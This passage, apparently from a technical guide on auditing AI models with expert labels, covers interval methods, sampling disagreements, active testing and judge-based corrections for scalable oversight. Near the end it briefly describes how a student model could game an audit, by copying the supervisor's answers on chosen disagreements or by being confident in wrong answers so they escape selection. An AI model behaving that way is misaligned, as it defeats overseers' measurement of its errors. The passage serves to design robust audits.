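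A clean sample also doesn't show how far the student's error rate is below the limit. With 300 labels, a student that makes a serious error once in 1,000 answers has a 74% chance of a clean result, and one that does so once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any number of independent trials an evaluator can feasibly run, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety.

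The remaining uncertainty can allow for many errors when a system is widely used. A student that answers 100,000 questions a day could make almost 1,000 serious errors a day and still stay below a 1% limit.

### Why small samples need other methods

The formulas that use 1.96 assume that measured results follow a normal distribution. This works well for large samples but can fail badly for small ones, especially when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the student makes no serious errors in 20 answers, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 answers can't prove that the student never makes such errors.

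Expert-labelled sets are often small because they are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. They simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with 200 sets of each size for each of 100 true accuracies. The usual 95% intervals rely on a normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

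*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested more methods and more extreme cases, with accuracies from 2% to 98%. The table shows how often the 95% intervals actually contained the true value.

| Method | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accuracy: normal approximation | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| One accuracy: bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
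| One accuracy: Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Paired difference: bootstrap | 62.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Paired difference: Bayesian | 98.6% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Paired difference: Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |

The bootstrap, which many researchers use when they distrust the normal approximation, repeatedly draws new samples from the measured data to estimate how much the result varies. It did no better than the normal approximation here. If a small sample contains no errors, every sample drawn from it will also contain none.

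For a single accuracy or error rate, there are three good alternatives:

- The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, contains every rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. It is safe but usually wider than necessary. In Arawjo's simulations it contained the true value 97.6% of the time.
- The Wilson interval approximates the same idea by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate rate, so it does not shrink to nothing after a clean sample.
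- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the data. After no serious errors in 20 answers, it gives a 95% upper bound of 13.3%, close to the exact 13.9%.

Suppose experts label 50 questions to measure the gain, and the student wins all five disagreements. The measured gain is ten points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 18.3 points under the normal approximation. Five disagreements are very little evidence that the student is better, even though this interval excludes zero. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and all five would go the same way one time in 16.

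The exact McNemar test makes this calculation for any number of disagreements. It ignores the questions on which both are right or both are wrong and asks how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If the student wins *b* disagreements and the supervisor wins *c*, then

*p* = 2 × the probability of at most min(*b*, *c*) heads in *b* + *c* fair tosses,

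capped at 1. Five wins to none gives *p* = 0.0625, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. Ten to five, the typical result of 100 labels in the running example, gives *p* = 0.30. Few disagreements are common in practice. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, used this test for 114 comparisons with a median of only 18 disagreements.

The exact test is cautious, so it misses more real differences than the formula predicts. In Kotawala's simulations its median power was 76%, compared with the formula's 80%. To make up for this, the running example needs about 500 labels instead of 463. A common variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, reached 79%. Arawjo recommends mid-p for small samples, though its worst-case false positive rate on simulated data was 7.7%, against 5.3% for the exact test. An auditor who most wants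 to avoid wrongly declaring that the student has surpassed its supervisor should use the exact test and collect the extra labels.

The developer will also want an interval for the size of the gain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary win for each side before applying the normal formula. In the worst case it contained the true difference 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it was slightly narrower on average. For the student that won all five disagreements, the Bonett–Price interval runs from almost zero to 19.2 points. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

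### Related questions count for less

All the counts so far assume that the questions are independent. If several of them concern the same document, a student that misreads the document may get them all wrong, and five labels then provide less information than five labels on separate documents. The standard correction multiplies the required number of labels by the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

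where *m* is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. A ρ of 0 means that the questions are unrelated, and 1 means that they all have the same result. In the running example, groups of five questions with a correlation of 0.2 would give a design effect of 1.8 and raise the count from 463 to 833.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems built from templates, each with many variants. The typical sampling error of a model's accuracy on 100 problems was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so extra variants added little information. Programming tasks from the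 same software repository were much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04, but Qiu estimated that 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

These figures concern the accuracy of one system. For a gain, the correction for grouping depends on how much the student's *lead* varies between groups. Kotawala found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 14 subjects. One model led another by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that lead. But the lead came mainly from certain subjects, and correcting for grouping by subject raised the requirement to 13,621 questions. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but it had a large effect because the subjects averaged 859 questions each.

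The larger figure applies if the 14 subjects are a sample from a wider range of subjects that the developer cares about. A developer who cares only about those 14 can fix each subject's share of the audit set, so that differences between subjects add nothing to the sampling error. On another mathematics benchmark, Qiu found that ordinary intervals contained the true score in 58% of samples when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied, and in 99% when it was fixed.

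Grouping is hard to correct for afterwards if there are only a few groups. A common method resamples whole groups from the data to see how much the result changes. In Qiu's tests, intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Ordinary intervals widened with a correlation estimated from earlier data contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. A developer should therefore spread the labels over as many sources as possible, ideally with one question from each. Where that is impractical, the developer should use results from earlier models to estimate the correlation.

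### Repeated answers to the same question

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again. If the student answers 100 questions five times each, the developer has 500 graded answers but only 100 independent questions. Treating the answers as independent would make the interval too narrow. Rewording a question doesn't create an independent one either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all the paraphrases of a question together when it estimates uncertainty.

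Repeated answers help if the developer first averages them for each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a measured difference between two models into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Averaging *K* answers per question divides the second part by *K* and leaves the first unchanged. In an example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

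Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the models' answers usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On a programming test with 164 problems, two models typically had to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowered this to 2 to 4 points.

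This is useful for an audit because more answers from the student are easy to generate, and on a yes/no task the existing gold label can grade them. If half the variance in the running example came from randomness in the student's answers, averaging ten answers per question would reduce the count from 463 labels to about 255. The result would describe the student's average accuracy over many attempts, which may differ from the accuracy of a system that takes a majority vote. If the supervisor is a person, the developer can average only the student's answers, because people remember their first answer.

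Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero is not a substitute for averaging several answers to each question. Miller warns that this changes the model's behavior and can turn randomness that averaging would remove into differences between questions, which averaging can't remove. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the smallest variance the developer can reach.

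## Choosing which items the experts label

In the running example, about 394 of the 463 random labels go to questions on which the student and the supervisor agree, and about 69 go to questions on which they disagree. On a yes/no task, labeling the agreements cannot change the measured gain. An auditor who samples only from the disagreements can therefore measure the gain with about 70 labels.

The gain equals *d* × (2*q* − 1), where *d* is the disagreement rate and *q* is the share of disagreements that the student wins. The developer already knows *d* and only has to estimate *q*. If the student wins 47 of 70 disagreements, the estimate of *q* is 67%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 56% to 77%. With *d* at 15%, the gain is about five percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.1. At this sample size, the exact test detects a lead of this size almost 80% of the time.

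As a rule of thumb, the auditor can multiply the count for a random sample by *d*. A five-point gain with 30% disagreement takes about 280 labels instead of 933, and a two-point gain with 5% disagreement takes about 49 instead of 973. The student and the supervisor still have to answer enough new questions to produce the disagreements, about 467 in the running example. If the supervisor is a person, this takes up the supervisor's time but not the experts'.

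Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, used this approach on a neural network that screens recordings from implanted heart monitors. The old and new versions of the network disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those, 93% fewer than if they had labelled every recording. Labels on disagreements measure the difference between two systems, but not the accuracy of either. To estimate the new network's specificity (the share of false alarms it correctly rejects), the researchers assumed that the old network's was still 72.7%, as they had measured earlier. On a second set of recordings, which experts labelled in full, the old network scored 81.4%. The new network's estimated specificity was similar on both sets, 87.5% using the disagreements and 88.9% using full labelling, but its apparent improvement was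 15 points by the first method and 7.5 by the second. The second set came from different patients, which may explain part of the gap.

With more than two possible answers, agreements still cancel out, but some labels on disagreements are wasted because both answers are wrong. If the student and the supervisor gave *different* wrong answers on 5% of all questions in the running example, the disagreement rate would rise to 20% and the auditor would need about 93 labels. The waste may be small in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

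The shortcut of labeling only disagreements also depends on measuring plain accuracy. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared sets of small classifiers in 108 conditions. Labels on the items where the classifiers disagreed, about 21% of each pool, were always enough to identify the most accurate classifier. Identifying the best classifier on a score that also counts how confident each one was in its errors always required more labels, on roughly another 41% of the pool.

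The F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms, has the same problem. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, in which two classifiers disagree on three. With the same labels on those three, the first classifier could score 0.20 against the second's 0, or 0.80 against 0.86, depending on the correct labels for the seven items where they agree. A developer should therefore choose the measure before choosing which items to label.

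### Errors hidden among the agreements

An audit of disagreements can establish a gain but cannot detect copying. In the running example, the shared errors make up 20% of the pool, and all of them are among the 85% of questions on which the student and the supervisor agree. The 70 labels would be the same whether all the answers they agree on were right, making the student 95% accurate, or all were wrong, making it 10% accurate. The gain would be five points in both cases.

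Models can give the same wrong answer, even when their confidence is high. According to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro gave the same answer to 257 of 321 medical exam questions, and 13 of those answers (5%) were wrong. In the running example, 20 of the 85 shared answers (24%) are wrong. In a small exploratory test on graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were typically confident in the wrong answers they shared.

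The auditor therefore needs a second random sample, drawn from the agreements. Of 100 labelled agreements, about 24 would be wrong, with a 95% interval of 17% to 33%. Shared errors would then make up between 14% and 28% of the whole pool. Together the two samples take 170 labels and contain about 24 shared errors, while the larger random sample takes 463 labels and contains 93.

A comparison model that never saw the supervisor's labels can help find the agreements between student and supervisor that matter most for copying. These are the questions on which only the comparison model gives a different answer, since a question that all three models answer the same way cannot show a difference between the student and the comparison model. With the error rates from the previous sections, these questions make up 10% to 15% of the pool, and the answer the student and supervisor share is wrong on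 at least two thirds of them. But experts who labelled only these would miss the questions that all three models get wrong, which are another 10% of the pool.

### Weighting unequal samples

If some questions are more likely to be selected than others, a simple average of the results is misleading. Weighting each labelled question by one divided by its probability of selection corrects this. Suppose the pool in the running example holds 10,000 questions and the experts label 160 of them.

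| | Disagreements | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Questions labelled | 75 | 85 |
| Probability of selection | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight | 20 | 100 |
| Student right | 50 | 65 |
| Supervisor right | 25 | 65 |

The weighted estimate of accuracy is (50 × 20 + 65 × 100) / 10,000, or 75%, for the student and (25 × 20 + 65 × 100) / 10,000, or 70%, for the supervisor. Both estimates are correct. Without the weights, the student would score 115 out of 160 (72%) and the supervisor 90 out of 160 (56%), so the gain would look like 16 points instead of five.

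The weights work because a question with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times when it enters the sample and not at all otherwise, so over many samples it counts once on average. Every question must have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for questions that never appear. If the auditor sampled only disagreements and treated them as the whole pool, the student's accuracy would come out at 67% and the supervisor's at 33%. The auditor can leave out the agreements when estimating the gain only because they are known to contribute zero to it.

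The best sample also depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. With the 160 labels in the table, the standard error of the gain is about 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for 160 random labels. The random sample is better for estimating the student's own accuracy, with a standard error of 3.4 points compared with 4.0.

### Active testing

Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced active testing in 2021 to estimate a model's performance from few labels. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the answer to every unlabelled item. The tester draws items at random, favoring those where the surrogate's predictions suggest the tested model will do badly, and weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. In the original version, the tester retrained the surrogate as new labels came in.

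Because the tester draws items one at a time without putting them back, the weights are slightly more complicated than one divided by a probability. If the pool has *N* items, the budget is *M* labels, and *qₘ* is the probability of the item drawn at step *m*, the weight is

*vₘ* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*qₘ*) − 1].

When every remaining item is equally likely to be chosen, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. An item with twice that probability gets a weight below 1. Without the weights, the tested model would look worse than it is, because the sample contains too many items that it gets wrong.

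Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. The surrogate could be a tenth the size of the tested model. On four text-classification tasks, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, which would need about 50% more labels to match it.

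The method did poorly in one case, which the researchers traced to bad labels. Of 45 items on which the tested model had done worst, 75% were mislabelled. A procedure that selects items with surprising results will also select items that the labellers got wrong.

Results on harder tasks are mixed. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) turned medical and science questions into true-or-false statements so that a model's uncertainty would be comparable across questions. Its best selection rule had about 40% less error than random sampling. Selecting questions by the model's raw uncertainty produced nearly twice the error of random sampling, because the model was often confident and wrong.

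Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighted active testing did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. They attribute this to the weights. Suppose a surrogate wrongly rates 100 questions in a pool of 10,000 as easy and gives each a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection. About 90% of audits will include none of them. An audit that includes one will count it as 1,000 questions, which moves measured accuracy by ten points. The estimate is right on average, but most audits will overstate accuracy and a few will greatly understate it.

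Liu and colleagues instead sorted the questions into five groups according to how much a small model's repeated answers varied. They sampled at random within each group and took more labels from groups where they expected more varied results. Every group got at least one label, which is enough to make the estimate unbiased, though measuring its uncertainty takes at least two per group. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, with an average of 23%. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random.

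That saving is modest compared with the 85% from labelling only disagreements. Active testing relies on guesses about which questions will be informative about one model's accuracy, whereas an auditor measuring a gain knows that the agreements are uninformative. Active testing is probably more useful for choosing which agreements to label when looking for shared errors, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones will be informative.

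### Hand-picked questions and planted errors

Experts could instead choose questions they consider hard, which can be a good way to find failures. But a hand-picked set has no selection probabilities, so its results do not generalize to the pool. Even the sign of the gain depends on whom the questions are hard for. In the running example, the student leads by 33 points on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, while the supervisor leads by 20 points on those the student gets wrong.

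An auditor can find errors with fewer labels by sampling likely errors more heavily, with known probabilities. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 5% of questions, and some signal flags a tenth of the pool where the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time. Finding 100 errors would take about 333 labels in the flagged tenth, compared with about 2,000 in a random sample of the whole pool. The auditor would still need a smaller sample from the rest of the pool, which would contain 40% of the supervisor's errors.

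Another model can provide such a signal. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the first model's answer was under a second model. On exam questions, a wrong answer was rated more improbable than a right one 73% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. The first model's own uncertainty gave 59%.

Using more models should find more errors, provided that the models differ. In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so almost every error would show up as a disagreement between models. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Comparing several models' answers is therefore more useful for choosing which questions need an expert than for finding the correct answer.

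Some models add almost nothing, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Instead of searching for real errors, an auditor can plant one in a correct answer and check whether the supervisor notices. The gold label takes almost no work because the auditor knows what changed. Auditors can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones too, so there would be about 50 in total.

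That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. This is almost certainly false for copied errors, which the supervisor makes itself. Planted errors can therefore show that a supervisor is careless, but a supervisor that catches them all may still have passed its own misconceptions on to the student.

Auditors can also plant a systematic mistake in the training labels, as the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments did for the longest questions, and check whether the student repeats it on new questions. This test shows whether the training method can pass on that kind of mistake, but not how many of the supervisor's real mistakes it has passed on.

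### Anchor subsets

Several research groups have tried to replace a large benchmark with a small fixed set of questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU's 14,000 questions. A typical method groups questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong and picks one "anchor" from each group. It then predicts a new model's full score from that model's results on the anchors.

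Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions for each new model. In one test, they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the ones used to build the methods. In the other, they built the methods on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

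| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor questions with a fitted prediction | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Best method for similar models | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random questions with a corrected prediction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Most of the methods learn how scores on a few questions relate to the full score, and that relationship changes when the models improve. The corrected prediction still worked because it uses the new model's results on random questions to correct its errors. For the stronger models, doubling the random sample to 100 questions worked even better, with an average error of 3.1 points.

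An audit of scalable oversight is usually closer to the second test, because it is meant to find out whether a student has surpassed earlier models. Newer work doesn't necessarily address this problem. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) built its predictions from models chosen to cover the full range of scores, which an auditor cannot do if the student is stronger than any earlier model.

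Anchor methods also require experts to label every question first, because researchers choose the anchors by looking at which questions earlier models got right. The methods reduce the computation needed to test a new model, but not the experts' work.

### Who draws the sample

All these calculations assume that the questions are chosen at random. A developer who wants a good result can violate this assumption, even unintentionally, without changing any labels. If a student is no better than its supervisor, a random sample will show a statistically significant lead for the student about one time in 40. A developer who privately draws and scores 20 samples has a 40% chance of getting at least one such result. Dropping questions as "ambiguous" after seeing the answers has a similar effect, as does leaving the student's weakest subjects out of the pool.

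The safest order is to fix the pool and the selection rule, then freeze the student and record its answers, and then draw the sample. Someone outside the development team should draw it, using a source of randomness that the developer cannot predict or repeat. Kuboyama took a similar precaution in one experiment by recording a digital fingerprint of each model's confidence scores before opening the labels, so that any later change would be detectable. Musgrove and colleagues note that medical regulators often require companies to describe in advance how they will obtain their validation labels.

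The student can also influence which items are drawn, because its answers determine which questions count as disagreements. Suppose the student in the running example adopts the supervisor's answer on half of their disagreements, choosing those where its own answer had an even chance of being right. Its accuracy stays at 75% and the gain at five points, but it now wins 83% of the remaining disagreements instead of 67%, and shared errors rise from 20% to almost 24% of the pool. Training that rewards agreement with the supervisor has the same effect, even if the student does not intend it. An auditor who reported only the share of disagreements the student won would see an improvement, while a random sample of agreements could reveal the additional errors.

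A selection rule based on the student's stated confidence is even easier to influence. A student that is confident in its wrong answers will give them a low probability of selection, and most audits will then miss them. The auditor can limit the damage by relying on signals the student does not control, such as the question's subject or a separate model's answers, and by setting a minimum probability for every question. If every agreement in the pool of 10,000 has at least a 1-in-100 chance of selection, and 100 of them are confident errors, the audit will miss all 100 about 37% of the time, instead of 90%.

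## Stretching gold labels with cheap judgments

A *cheap judge* is a model or non-expert that can score many answers at low cost, but with unknown bias. Having it score 10,000 of the student's answers would almost eliminate the sampling error but leave the bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the raw scores can be very misleading when the tested models are better than the judge. Suppose several models answer yes/no questions, and each is right wherever the judge would be right and on some other questions too. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so its scores rank the models in reverse order of accuracy.

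Gold labels can remove this bias. The best-known method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

1. The judge scores a large number of answers that have no gold labels, and the auditor averages the scores.
2. The judge also scores the answers that do have gold labels. The average difference between its scores and the experts' is an estimate of its bias.
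3. The auditor subtracts the bias from the average in step 1.

Suppose the judge marks 81% of 10,000 student answers correct. Experts check another 200 answers drawn at random and mark 73% of them correct, while the judge marks 79% of them correct. The judge overestimates the share of correct answers by about six points, so the corrected estimate is 81 − 6 = 75%.

If *f* is the judge's score for an answer and *Y* is the experts' score, then

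estimate = (average *f* on *N* unlabelled answers) + (average *Y* − *f* on *n* gold answers),

variance = Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

Scoring more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. The second term depends on the number of gold labels and on how consistently the judge's scores track the experts'. A constant bias in the judge's scores doesn't increase the second term, because it adds nothing to the variance of *Y* − *f*. But if the judge's errors are erratic, the second term can be larger than Var(*Y*)/*n*, and the auditor would get a more precise estimate from the gold labels alone.

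A tuned version, often called PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = (average *Y* on gold answers) + λ × (average *f* on unlabelled answers − average *f* on gold answers).

In the example, the judge's average was two points lower on the gold answers than on the rest, which suggests that the experts happened to draw slightly harder questions. The tuned method therefore raises the experts' 73%, but by less than the full two points if the judge is unreliable. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The variance is lowest when

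λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*f*)].

To put numbers on this, suppose the judge's verdicts on all the student's answers look like this:

| | Judge marks it right | Judge marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 71% | 4% |
| **Student wrong** | 10% | 15% |

The best weight is then about 0.65, and the tuned estimate is 73 + 0.65 × 2 = 74.3%. Its standard error is 2.5 points, compared with 2.6 for plain PPI and 3.1 for the 200 gold labels alone. Without a judge, the auditor would need about 311 gold labels for the same precision.

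### How many labels a judge saves

The number of gold labels a judge saves depends on R², the squared correlation between its scores and the experts'. Chen, Guo and Li derive a planning rule in their power analysis that if the judge scores far more items than the experts do, the number of gold labels needed falls by a fraction of about R². An R² of 0.5 halves the number, and 0.9 cuts it by 90%. The judge in the example has an R² of 0.36, so it saves a little over a third of the labels.

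Developers more often report how frequently a judge agrees with experts, which can be a poor guide to R². If a student is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks every answer as correct agrees with the experts on 95% of answers. But its R² is zero, because identical marks give no information about which answers are wrong. For yes/no marks, Chen, Guo and Li show how to calculate R² from the student's accuracy, the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of right answers it marks as right) and its *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong).

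Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the same problem as a two-stage design, in which a model scores every item and people review a random subset. If *M* is the total number of items scored by the model and *n* the number reviewed, the result is as precise as *n\** reviews without a model, where

1/*n\** = (1 − R²)/*n* + R²/*M*.

With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 machine-scored items, 65 human reviews are as informative as 200 reviews without machine scores. With 100 reviews, 400 machine-scored items are enough to match the same 200. However many items the model scores, the number of reviews cannot fall below (1 − R²) × *n\**, which is 60 here. A larger pool helps little when the judge is poor. With an R² of 0.1, matching 100 reviews takes 95 reviews with a pool of 200 items and 92 with a pool of 400.

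The same formula applies to the gain, but with a different R². For each question, the auditor subtracts the supervisor's score from the student's, once using the experts' scores and once using the judge's. R² is then the squared correlation between these two differences across questions. A judge can grade individual answers well and still be poor at telling which of two answers is better. The table shows how many randomly sampled gold labels the running example would need to detect the five-point gain with 80% power.

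| R² for the difference | 2,000 questions scored | 10,000 questions scored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 463 | 463 |
| 0.1 | 427 | 419 |
| 0.3 | 348 | 329 |
| 0.5 | 262 | 237 |
| 0.7 | 166 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 49 |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this approach on comparisons between machine translation systems, using 20 to 200 human-scored items and 800 items scored only by an automatic metric. The 95% intervals from a language model's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals based on the same scores contained it about 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

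An auditor has to estimate R² from a pilot study before choosing the sample size. If the estimate is too high, the audit will have too few gold labels and less power than planned.

### The limit for judges weaker than the student

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge cannot reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half if its marks match the experts' at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. On a yes/no task where the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, its marks match the experts' exactly as often as its own answers are right. The limit then applies if the judge is right at least half the time but is no more accurate than the model.

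A judge that marked every answer as correct would match the experts exactly as often as the student is right. Compared with that judge, the real one gains a match for every student error it catches and loses one for every false alarm. If it has no more matches in total, it must have at least as many false alarms as caught errors, so at most half of the answers it flags are wrong.

Now call the share of flagged answers that are really wrong the judge's *precision*, and the share of wrong answers that it flags its *recall*. When the judge's marks correlate positively with the experts',

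R² = (precision − error rate)/(1 − error rate) × (recall − flag rate)/(1 − flag rate),

where the error rate is the student's and the flag rate is the share of answers that the judge flags. Neither fraction can be greater than 1. With precision at most one half, the first fraction can't be greater than one half either, and so neither can R². The full proof also covers negative correlations. Dorner and colleagues proved separately that tuned PPI has the lowest variance of any unbiased method for yes/no marks, so a cleverer formula would not help.

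Saving even half of the labels requires a student that is almost never wrong and a judge that catches nearly all of its errors. If the student is right 75% of the time, a judge no more accurate than the student can save at most (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third, of the labels.

In practice the savings were often much smaller. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving in expert labels for several judges and evaluated models. It exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, GPT-4's judgments saved at most nearly half of the expert labels, and only for some models. Using a judge's probability for each answer instead of a simple verdict increased the savings, but they stayed below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

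Scalable oversight is largely about situations where the developer has no cheap, trustworthy judge that is more accurate than the student. If the developer had one, it could use that judge as the supervisor.

### The supervisor as judge

The easiest cheap judge to get is the supervisor itself, which has usually answered every question already. In the running example, its marks are almost useless for measuring the student's accuracy, because it marks 87% of the student's right answers as right but also 80% of the wrong ones. The R² is 0.007, so using the marks saves less than 1% of the labels.

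The supervisor's marks are somewhat more useful for measuring the gain. They score the student as losing every disagreement with the supervisor, but it actually wins two thirds of them. The correlation between the marks and the true differences is therefore negative, at −0.31, which gives an R² of about 0.10. Gao and colleagues point out that a negative correlation saves as many labels as a positive one of the same size, because λ can be negative. With 10,000 questions scored, the number of expert labels needed falls from 463 to about 420.

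The supervisor's marks only show where the disagreements are here. PPI uses this information to correct for a random sample that contains too many or too few disagreements. An auditor who labels only disagreements uses the same information much more effectively and needs about 70 labels. The supervisor's verdict is the same on all of those questions, so PPI can't use it to reduce the number of labels further.

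If the student is right wherever the supervisor is right, the supervisor marks all the student's errors as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that if such a supervisor is right more than half the time, its marks can reduce the number of labels needed to measure the student's accuracy by at most a ninth.

A different judge could reduce the 70 labels further by predicting which side is correct in each disagreement. If it were right 80% of the time whichever side was correct, R² on the disagreements would be one third, and about 47 labels would be enough. But the student is right in only 67% of disagreements. A judge that is no more accurate than the student can reduce the 70 labels by at most a quarter, and by only a tenth if it is equally accurate whichever side is correct.

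In simulations, Gao and colleagues found that a prediction-powered test based on the normal distribution could produce too many false positives when there were few human labels. They recommend a permutation test, which compares the observed result with the results from randomly reversing the score differences.

### Judges that can save more

The limit does not apply when checking an answer is substantially easier than producing it. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the student could save up to three quarters of the labels. Debate and critique aim to make checking easier, so a judge that uses them might save more labels. An auditor could test this by comparing R² with and without debate.

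How much a judge helps also depends on the task. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares machine judgments, corrected by a different method explained below, with the same human labels used alone. None of the seven judges tested improved on the human labels on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but the small model GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

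A specialized judge may also do better than a general one. Gao and colleagues compared MetricX, a metric trained to assess translations, with BLEU, an older measure based on word overlap with a reference translation. MetricX narrowed the intervals substantially more than BLEU did. But training such a judge also requires gold labels. If the auditor used the same labels to train the judge and to correct it, the judge would look more accurate than it is on new items.

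Another option is to divide the questions into groups, since a judge that is weaker than the student overall may be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the saving in gold labels was larger within most subjects than overall, but it never reached half. Even when the stronger models judged GPT-4, Claude's judgments could save more than half the labels in only six subjects, and Llama's in only one.

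The auditor can also give the experts more items from groups where the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, a model scores 500 items of each of two types, with an R² of 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews then takes at least 94 reviews, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. By Kim's formula, it takes about 101 if the experts review both types at the same rate. It takes 195 in a poor design that puts 150 reviews on the first type, where the judge is already reliable, and 45 on the second. Across the cases Kim examined, uneven allocation saved at most 12.9% over equal rates.

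### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Lee and colleagues use an older correction from medical testing, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Instead of estimating the judge's average bias, the auditor uses gold labels to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. The share of answers that the judge marks as right is

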